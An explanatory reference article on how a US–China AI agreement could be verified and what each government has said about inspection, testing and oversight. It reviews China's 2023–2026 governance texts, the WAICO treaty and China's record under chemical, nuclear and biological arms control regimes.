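# What the United States and China have said about verifying international AI agreements

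## What checking an AI agreement would involve, and who speaks for each government

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) could range from a shared list of principles to a ban on building certain systems. If an agreement limits what a country may build, the other parties need a way to check whether that country is complying. This problem is most acute between the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable of their time) and whose governments both treat AI as a matter of national security. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem with missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants, and most of the vocabulary of verification comes from them.

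Verification means gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. This is close to the wording in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) has nearly the same definition. The sixteen government experts who agreed on that text by consensus included a senior adviser in the US State Department's verification bureau and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. Officials of both governments have therefore accepted a common definition, though it was written for weapons and the report is not binding.

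The handbook also describes a "rule of reciprocity", under which a party that wants to examine others closely must usually accept equally close examination itself. In what follows, reciprocal scrutiny means checks that each side accepts on the same terms it asks of the other. Unilateral monitoring means checks that one state carries out by its own means, or imposes as a condition of trade, without accepting the same in return. Both can use the same tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to confirm where exported American chips are, who has them and what they are used for, and adds that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements. Such checks would be reciprocal only if they also covered chips in American data centres.

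### The parts of a verification system

A declaration is a state's formal report of its own facilities or activities, which others may then check. Arms control treaties usually require a baseline declaration at the start and updates later. For AI, a declaration would cover compute, meaning the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models, and would give the number and type of chips in each data centre. It could also list large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a version in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. A declaration would not include model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model and that a thief would most want. But a list of sites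 and capacities is useful to a rival's military planners, and the board notes that such basic facts can reveal other strategic information.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check other states from outside. It needs no permission to use them. Some Cold War treaties forbade interference with them, and the START treaties required each side to open its missile silos on request so that satellites could count the missiles. Overhead images show a data centre's buildings and cooling plant, but not what its chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such methods can reveal another state's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in compute or power, but are of limited use for checking rules about computations. Spies and intercepted communications might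 reveal more, including information about training runs and staff, but using them would have political consequences.

On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility. Visits may be routine, random or at short notice. Challenge inspections are the most contentious kind because they follow a suspicion of cheating. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, look at power and cooling equipment, and question employees. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an advocacy article in AI Frontiers, compares this approach with the supervision of banks and nuclear plants. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Treaties often protect secrets through managed access, under which the host may cover equipment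 or switch off certain computers during a visit. That works at a missile factory, where the computers are incidental, but it is less suited to a data centre, where the computers are what inspectors need to examine.

Technical monitoring fills the gap with instruments that stay in place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, describes three kinds: security features inside the chips that log their activity, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Technical monitoring carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets, because a network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange during training, and a badly designed tap could reveal code or model weights.

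Cryptography offers a partial answer. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Some recent chips support a form of this, called confidential computing, but the Scientific Advisory Board cautions that it is probably not secure against every state-level attacker. Harack and colleagues therefore propose adding a data centre that both sides have physically vetted, where the sensitive comparisons could run.

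Incident notification means telling the other side about a serious AI accident or misuse, whether as a duty or as a practice. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, would add consultation and review after the incident. A notice reveals a failure, and perhaps the weakness behind it, without exposing chips or model weights. Notices alone are weak evidence of compliance because the receiving side cannot tell what went unreported.

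### An imagined agreement: a ban on training above a set amount of compute

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban any training run that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that researchers count to measure compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

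A limit of this kind is harder to check than a total ban. When the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, a single missile was proof of a violation. Under a compute cap both sides keep their chips and go on training below the line. Each would have to show the other:

- how many AI chips it has and where they are, with records that inspectors can compare against the chips themselves;
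- that newly made or imported chips go to declared sites;
- what its large clusters were doing, closely enough to rule out a forbidden run, including one split into stages or spread over several data centres;
- that it has no hidden data centres;
- that its engineers can speak to inspectors, or report a violation, without punishment.

New chips are probably the easiest item to check, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Existing chips are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could identify which company owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

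Whether a hidden site matters depends on where the two sides set the limit, and rough arithmetic shows how much. The time a run takes is

T = C / (N × r × u)

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training; take u as 0.4. Then 10,000 such chips reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. They draw about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out. One open-source detection program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every facility above that size and missed every one below it.

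A violator could break a lower limit of 10^24 with 1,000 chips in the same 29 days, using a building whose cooling units look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Breaking a higher limit of 10^27 would take 100,000 chips more than nine months. A site that large is difficult to conceal, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out. Their satellite estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, it seems that the stricter the limit, the more a party has to rely on access that only the other government can grant.

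Harack and colleagues judge that rules on the computations inside known data centres could not be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need little preparation, but consider their effect uncertain. The Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building the checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

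Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for verification tools that are still immature. This is plausible for counting chips or confirming that a site has no power, but less so for determining what a running cluster is doing. These are engineering judgements, separate from the dispute among US officials over whether an agreement with China could be verified at all.

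### A scale for reading official statements

Governments seldom say outright whether they accept verification. They endorse "oversight", agree to talks, or offer to share methods, and each of these is easy to overinterpret. The scale below is this reference's own, and neither government uses it. It is ordered roughly by how much foreigners would learn, from least to most.

| Level | What the government has said or done | What the other side would learn |
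|---|---|---|
| Silence | It has made no known official statement on the point | Nothing |
| General principle | It endorses safety or oversight without naming a check on itself | Nothing specific |
| Dialogue | It agrees to discuss AI risks with the other side | What its officials choose to say |
| Exchange of testing methods | It shares how it tests models for dangerous abilities | Methods, without access to models |
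| Incident notification | It undertakes to report serious accidents or misuse | The failures it reports |
| Declaration | It formally reports chips, data centres or large training runs | The extent of its compute, on trust until someone checks |
| Outside testing | It lets foreign or international testers examine its models | How a model behaves and, with deep access, something of its design |
| Inspection | It admits foreign or international inspectors to its facilities | Hardware, records and staff; with instruments, training runs |

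A government may have said nothing because nobody asked or because it is keeping its bargaining position private, so silence does not mean refusal. Governments also do not have to move through the levels in order. A state might report accidents while keeping its testing methods secret.

A statement receives a level only for scrutiny that the government offers to accept itself. A demand to inspect the other side's data centres does not change the speaker's own level. Neither does an end-use check, in which officials of the exporting state visit a foreign buyer to confirm that a controlled product is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as the buyer said, because the visit exposes nothing in the exporter's own country. National technical means have no level, since a state can use them without anyone's consent.

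The US–China AI talks that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit are only dialogue until the two sides agree on something more definite. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries over access, verification and security could disrupt even this dialogue.

### Who speaks for each government

In Washington, White House statements carry the most authority. These include the president's remarks, executive orders, strategies and the fact sheets issued after summits. The Treasury speaks on economic talks with Beijing, which its secretary has led in Trump's second term. The State Department conducts diplomacy and explains American votes at the United Nations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls on chips.

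Congress speaks separately from the administration. It can pass laws that bind the executive, and a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A bill, a committee report or a senator's letter is evidence of what Congress might accept, which can be quite different from what the administration has offered.

Xi Jinping and the central organs of the Communist Party set China's policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that policy into plans and regulations. The foreign ministry publishes position papers, speaks at the United Nations and answers journalists' questions at regular briefings. The commerce ministry runs China's own export controls and responds to American ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including generative AI, so its rules are demands on companies at home rather than offers to other countries.

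When both governments describe the same meeting, each account is good evidence only of the issuing government's own position. A signed text is stronger evidence than a spokesperson's answer, and an unprepared answer is the weakest.

Statements by state media, scholars and former officials are evidence of opinion, not of policy. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua publishes commentaries, but it also carries leaders' speeches and official accounts of meetings, which are official wherever they appear. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls for rigorous testing before release and for records that outsiders can check without seeing a model's weights. This shows that such ideas circulate in China, but it does not change the government's own level on the scale. The same proposal would rank near the top if a ministry made it and offered to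 admit foreign testers.

The same applies to American think tanks, including RAND, and to joint papers such as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). That paper, by American, Chinese and other authors, sorts possible checks into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and says that practical arrangements will still require engagement with the public authorities. Former officials are the hardest to place, since they may know their government's thinking and sometimes test ideas on its behalf in private meetings. A government can freely disown what they say, so their remarks can help to explain an official position but cannot substitute for one.

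## Testing and oversight in China's international AI initiatives

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China put forward four general texts on how the world should govern AI, along with a treaty founding a new international organisation. Xi Jinping announced the first text, and the other three came out of the World AI Conference, a yearly gathering of officials, companies and researchers in Shanghai. None of the four texts is legally binding, but they are the fullest account of what the Chinese government means by testing and oversight at the international level. How much scrutiny the texts offer depends on who would do the testing, whose systems would be tested, under what authority, and who would see the results.

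### The Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023)

Xi presented the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum of 17–18 October 2023, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN then forwarded it to the Secretary-General in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Initiative has about as much authority as a non-binding Chinese statement can have.

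The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The general idea is that more dangerous systems should face stricter control. The initiative does not define the levels, and it is unclear whether a system's level would depend on its abilities, its use or the compute used to train it. Only levels based on compute would help with a limit on training.

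China's initiatives also do not specify who should test AI systems. They call on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but the reviewer could be the company itself, a ministry or a foreign institute. They call on countries to exchange information on governance and share best practices, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", but do not mention test results.

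The Initiative is more definite on sovereignty. It says suppliers of AI products should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". A country that buys a Chinese model could therefore require tests under its own law, and the Chinese supplier would have to comply. This would give foreign governments a limited check, covering only what a company chooses to sell abroad and not models that stay in Chinese data centres.

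China also supported talks at the UN on "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on AI development, security and governance. The proposal did not mention inspectors, reporting duties or access to models.

The first practical follow-up to the Initiative was domestic. In early November 2023 Gao Lin spoke to the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. He was a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already regulated AI companies in the country. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, he proposed using the Initiative to guide new standards and making it a key part of international exchanges.

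### The Shanghai Declaration (July 2024)

Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) as an effort to extend and implement the Initiative. The Declaration repeats the Initiative's phrase about a testing system based on risk levels and specifies who should set it up, which the Initiative did not. It assigns the task to "countries", "in light of their national conditions" and alongside their own laws. National governments would therefore do the testing or at least appoint the testers.

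In a second passage, the participants agreed to work with international organisations and professional institutes to "share policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation". This is closest to an exchange of testing methods on the scale in the previous section. A Chinese institute could explain how it checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen without disclosing which Chinese models failed. The undertaking is also loose, with no date or named partner. The declaration lists no signatories, and it ends with the participants looking forward to "positive responses" from governments and others.

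The declaration weakened two elements of the Initiative. It replaced the proposed international institution with a "governance mechanism of a global scope" that has the UN as its main channel. The Initiative called for all AI to remain under human control, but the declaration mentions "human decision-making and supervision" only in a sentence about using AI to govern AI. The declaration kept the line on obeying the laws of the receiving country and added one next to it on every country's right to independent development.

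### The Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025)

Testing appears in three of the thirteen points of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Point 10, on safety, calls for "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", for sharing information about risks and threats, and for "traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse. Point 9 calls for regular safety assessments of the AI systems that public bodies use in fields such as health care and transport. This is the only call for regular assessments in the four texts, and it does not specify who should carry them out.

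The phrase most relevant to verification is in Point 12, which encourages leading AI countries to help build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". In trade, mutual recognition means that a laboratory in one country tests a product against an agreed standard, and the regulator in another country accepts the certificate without repeating the test. The plan does not explain how this would work for AI. Recognition could cover the results of tests on models, or only the qualifications of the testing bodies. Chinese also uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it is unclear whether the assessments would cover one or both.

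Point 12 is about capacity building, meaning help for developing countries that lack expertise and infrastructure, and it lists the platforms with joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. A commentary on the plan in China Daily, a state newspaper, also treated the platforms as capacity building. The expected partner therefore seems to be a developing country that uses Chinese AI, rather than a rival that wants to check it.

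The plan also endorses the international bodies that write technical standards, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and calls for a "unified computing power standard system". A common measure of compute would be useful if states ever had to declare how much they have. However, the plan lists the standard system under the construction of data centres and networks, and does not mention reporting. It also limits one of its calls for openness to "non-sensitive technology resources", without saying who would decide what is sensitive.

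### What the 2026 conference added

The July 2026 conference was a bigger diplomatic event, and Xi gave the opening address. Its main text was the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, so it is better evidence of China's views than of what the delegates from more than 100 countries and organisations would accept.

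None of the statement's fifteen points calls for testing AI models. The point on security calls for "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems". These are ordinary tools of a national regulator, and nothing suggests that foreigners would do the monitoring. Arms control researchers use "technical monitoring" differently, to mean instruments in data centres. The statement also restores the demand that AI always remain under human control, which was missing from the 2025 plan.

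Some later passages are more concrete. They call on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", fit their large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. They also call for clear limits on the authority of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and for "mechanisms for behavior tracing and risk alert". Another point calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" in connection with the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. None of these passages identifies anyone who would check the companies or read the records of agents' behavior.

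The 2025 plan applied mutual recognition to safety assessments. The 2026 statement applies it to standards instead, with the stated aim of lowering "the costs and thresholds of international AI cooperation". Two countries can recognise each other's standards without seeing any test results, so the 2026 commitment is smaller, and it is also more commercial.

In his speech, Xi similarly called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for countries to align their governance rules and technical standards more closely, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets this as a rebuke of American policy,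 presumably the export controls. The same argument could be used against intrusive checks that a rival demanded for its own security, although Xi did not apply it to verification.

The conference also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that China's economic planning agency and other departments issued the first plan, which covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. Either plan may have testing terms that go beyond the Chair's Statement.

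A month later Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, described the danger more bluntly in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. He noted reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure, and urged countries to face such risks together. As examples of China's response, he cited its rules for generative AI services, its AI Safety Governance Framework and its work on new legislation, all of which are domestic. Internationally, he proposed "universally accepted international rules and coordination mechanisms", with the UN as the main channel.

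### How the wording changed

The table sets the four texts side by side.

| | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Chair's Statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system "based on AI risk levels"; no tester named | The same system, which each country sets up for itself | A "risk testing and evaluation system"; regular assessment of public-sector AI | No clause on testing models |
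| Risk levels | "Tiered and category-based management" | Named, not defined | "Categorized and tiered management approaches" | "Tiered and category-based management" |
| Traceability | Technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | The same | Management systems for AI services | Tracing of agents' behaviour; traceable data |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | Human supervision of AI used in governance | "Controllability" only | AI "always remains under human control" |
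| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey the receiving country's laws | The same, plus a right to independent development | A general principle of the plan | A principle of the new organisation |
| What countries would share | Information and best practices | Testing and certification practices | Information on risks; recognition of safety assessments | Best practices; recognition of standards |

Traceability became the most specific of these ideas, changing from a quality that all AI should have to a record of what an agent did. The texts of 2025 and 2026 also cover emergencies in more detail. The idea of risk levels did not advance, and after almost three years none of the texts gave a threshold for them, whether in compute, abilities or type of use.

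The language on testing became more specific and was then omitted from the 2026 chair's statement. China has not disowned the earlier texts, and a chair's statement need not repeat them, so the omission should not be read as a withdrawal. But there is little evidence after 2025 that each conference is developing the testing language further.

The series answers one of the four questions and part of another. The declaration makes national governments responsible for setting up tests under their own laws. The texts describe the systems to be tested only as "AI" in general, except that the 2025 plan mentions public-sector systems. No text authorizes a foreign or international body to conduct tests or requires a country to show its results to another.

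### Would shared standards let outsiders check?

On a hopeful reading, the language about shared testing is the beginning of outside scrutiny. The best support for this reading is the 2024 promise to share testing and certification practices and the 2025 phrase about mutual recognition of safety assessments. A regulator that accepts a foreign certificate needs some reason to trust the laboratory that did the testing. In other industries, the two sides often build that trust by examining each other's laboratories or by testing the same samples and comparing the results. For AI, a Chinese and a foreign institute might run the same tests on the same model and compare scores. Each would learn how competent the other is, and their engineers would find it easier to design a later agreement on verification.

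The Initiative's support for an international institution and the plan's call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" also fit this reading, though less clearly. An institution could have inspectors, or only a secretariat and an annual conference.

The other reading is that every check stays with the national regulator and countries only exchange information. The clearest evidence is the phrase "in light of their national conditions", which the 2024 text attaches directly to the testing system. The Initiative's respect for differences in policies and practices also supports this reading, as does the principle of national sovereignty in the 2025 plan. Mutual recognition fits this reading at least as well as the first, because the importing country relies on the exporter's test instead of its own.

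China may also have a commercial motive. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, discusses how China promotes its standards abroad in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"). She says it has for years used methods that include mutual-recognition agreements, placing Chinese experts in standards bodies, and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. If she is right, a platform for recognising safety assessments could spread Chinese test methods to other countries without foreign testers coming to China.

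On the wording alone, the second reading is stronger because it explains nearly every passage. The first depends on a phrase from 2025 that no longer referred to safety assessments a year later. Still, no text forbids foreign testing, and China could cite its own earlier language if it wanted to move towards allowing it.

Outsiders can also test Chinese models whose weights have been published. Anyone abroad can download such a model and test it for dangerous abilities without asking the company or the government. The texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all promote open source, while the Shanghai Declaration mentions only a general "spirit of openness". In practice, open weights may let foreigners learn more than any of the clauses on testing would. However, publishing one model's weights does not commit a company to publishing the next model's. The Chair's Statement calls for respect for "the independent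 choices of enterprises" in the same point that promotes open source.

Tests on a finished model show what it can do, but even under generous terms they would not show how much compute went into it, and they cannot cover a model that nobody has submitted. Verifying a ban on training above 10^25 operations, like the one imagined in the previous section, would require evidence about chips and data centres, and the Chinese initiatives have no provision for gathering it.

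### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and it is the only part of the series that has become a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries, including Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although China's other texts make the UN the main channel.

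More countries followed within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed a day later, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and Sytnik reports that Wang was speaking of 38 founding members by 12 August. The United States is not among them, nor is any other member of the G7 or any member of the European Union. Membership is open to all states, but while the United States is outside, WAICO could not check American and Chinese AI on equal terms, whatever powers it had. The United States may also make it harder for other countries to belong. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, a technology alliance that the United States launched, and Sytnik describes a draft American warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

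The founding text gives WAICO no monitoring or review function in either of two detailed accounts of it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 includes among the organisation's purposes addressing AI risks together and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 restricts it to civilian AI and lists its functions:

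- matching supply and demand for AI among the members;
- cooperation on capacity building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices;
- joint work on science, technology and open-source software;
- promoting global AI governance in step with the UN;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

Nothing on this list requires members to report on their models or chips, or to allow visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, by comparison, provides for inspectors. The restriction to civilian AI would also make any checking harder, because the same data centre can train models for both a company and an army.

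Sytnik, working from the text that Russia's foreign ministry published, adds that WAICO has no standing independent body of technical experts, despite its role in aligning standards. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. She also finds no limit on one donor's share of the budget and no compulsory public register of contributions. Those gaps would matter a good deal if the organisation began to test its members' systems.

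The organization might be able to take on a testing or review role later. Its only permanent organs are a Council of all the members and a Secretariat, but the Council may create subsidiary bodies. The Council decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members joined, the quorum would be 26, and at a meeting of that size 18 votes would be enough if nobody abstained. (For 29 members, Magliveras puts the minimum at 13 votes, but rounding up at both steps gives 14.) China has one vote and no veto, so in principle the other members could set up a testing or review body over its objection. But the body would probably have to fit within the functions in Article 3, and a member that objected to it could leave on a year's notice.

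At a meeting in Beijing, Iranian officials suggested that WAICO create a department for ethical questions, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The article calls the meeting the organisation's first summit. One of the officials said that some other members supported the idea, but his reported remarks did not mention inspection or testing.

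The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026 (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to do so and described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

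Russia has also acted, by government decree. The business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the decree. The date is more likely to be right for the decree, since the agreement could take effect then only if two more countries had completed ratification within three weeks of China. Until a third ratification is confirmed, it is safest to treat WAICO as an organisation that its members have formally founded but are still setting up.

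## China on sovereignty, arms control verification and outside limits on AI

China's AI initiatives leave testing to each national government, and published accounts of WAICO describe no inspectors. China may object to foreign inspectors in general, or only to inspection on terms it considers unequal. Its officials have said a good deal about data sovereignty, and more about inspecting chemical plants and monitoring nuclear tests, but they seldom connect these subjects to AI.

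### Cyber-sovereignty

Cyber-sovereignty is the Chinese doctrine that each state governs the networks, data and technology in its territory without outside interference. In December 2015 China made respect for it the first of four principles for governing the internet. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a government white paper, derives the doctrine from the equality of states under the UN Charter. It says that countries have jurisdiction over "information and communications infrastructure, resources, data, and relevant activities within their territories", and the right to protect important data from interference and theft.

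The white paper discusses military AI under a separate heading and does not explicitly apply cyber-sovereignty to it, but the doctrine is easy to extend to AI. A data centre is infrastructure, model weights and training logs are data, and a training run is an activity on Chinese soil. Under the doctrine, foreign inspectors would need Beijing's consent to enter a Chinese data centre, copy its records or question its engineers. An instrument inside the building that reported to a foreign authority would also need consent. The doctrine is harder to apply to satellite photography, which does not involve access to a network.

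The doctrine protects American data centres from China in the same way. It also leaves China free to accept inspections, because a government exercises its sovereignty when it signs an inspection treaty.

### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, makes part of the doctrine a legal duty for companies and individuals. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it would cover model weights, training logs and a list of the chips in a data centre. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its licence. The authorities can also fine the staff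 responsible.

Article 36 restricts how companies can respond to orders they receive directly from foreign authorities. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require a company within their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is. If the data is in China, Article 36 requires the company to get Beijing's permission before handing it over.

It is less clear that Article 36 would obstruct an AI agreement. The article covers requests from foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies, and an international inspectorate might be neither. An American export control officer is closer to law enforcement, since the Bureau of Industry and Security investigates and penalises violations. More importantly, Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity.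 A treaty with inspection terms would therefore give them a legal basis for approving inspectors' requests.

Other rules could still limit what inspectors see. The same law sets stricter controls for "core data", which bears on national security and the most important parts of the economy, and leaves state secrets to a separate law. Officials could place the most useful evidence in either category. Staff who answered inspectors' questions could also break the counter-espionage law, which, as revised in 2023, penalises the illegal provision of state secrets, intelligence or other data related to national security. An engineer could hardly know in advance which answers it covered, so any agreement that relied on interviews would have to protect the people interviewed.

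China has proposed a similar rule for other countries. In its Global Initiative on Data Security, launched in September 2020, China asked states not to use companies or individuals to obtain data located in another country without that country's permission.

American inspectors have already examined sensitive Chinese business records on agreed terms. For years China refused to let the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if this continued. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had gained complete access for the first time. China's securities regulator listed reciprocity first among the agreement's terms, meaning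 that each side could inspect firms in the other's territory. The Data Security Law had been in force for a year by then and did not stop the inspections. But audit files are much less sensitive than model weights, and Chinese companies would have lost access to American investors if China had refused.

### China's record in other treaties

The best evidence that China will accept foreign inspectors comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members declare the relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. China's State Council Information Office says that China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial facilities. The total averages about 25 inspections a year since the convention took effect in 1997.

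These civilian visits are a fairly close parallel to AI verification, because the inspectors look for banned products in plants that also make legal ones, and the owners have commercial secrets to protect. China has more declared industrial facilities than any other member, so it has carried the heaviest burden under rules that apply to everyone. In April 2023 it submitted a position paper on industry verification, with the stated aim of making the system more reasonable and efficient. China may have been asking for fewer visits, but it did not ask to end them.

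Some other inspections suit China's interests. Japan must destroy the chemical weapons its forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, and the work has missed four deadlines. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a visit to three places in Jilin province by the OPCW's director-general and diplomats from 12 countries. They came by invitation and examined Japan's progress, so the visit is weak evidence of how China would treat inspectors who suspected China itself.

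China is more guarded about challenge inspections. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that members should not abuse these inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever requested one. Inspections for forbidden AI training runs would raise the same concern, because inspectors would have to look through a great deal of unrelated work, some of it possibly military.

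The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China wants to negotiate "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism" and also supports a dedicated agency for biological arms control. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets. People now expect China to raise the same objections to verifying AI agreements. China's support for a biological weapons protocol is weaker evidence that it would accept verification than its record of chemical inspections, because backing a protocol that nobody is close to concluding commits it to very little.

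China has accepted another kind of monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Chinese institutions run the monitoring stations in China, but the treaty's preparatory commission certifies them and receives their data in Vienna, where other signatories can use it. The commission has certified six of these stations since December 2016, most recently one in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound. The stations are a useful precedent for instruments that stay in place and report abroad. However, the host operates them, and a station that detects distant explosions reveals much less about its host than a network tap inside a data centre would. Neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty when the white paper came out.

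China also supports talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. It says the treaty should be "multilateral, nondiscriminatory, and internationally verifiable" and include all the key countries. These conditions may be matters of principle, but they also let China endorse verification while limits on production are still far off.

China is least open about its own nuclear arsenal. The government says each country should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and "in accordance with their national conditions", a phrase the Shanghai Declaration also uses for AI testing. It considers openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind at present, and presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?* that the white paper may disappoint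 readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but that such detail was never likely. China notifies some countries of missile launches, as it did before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It also has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The United States has a similar privilege.

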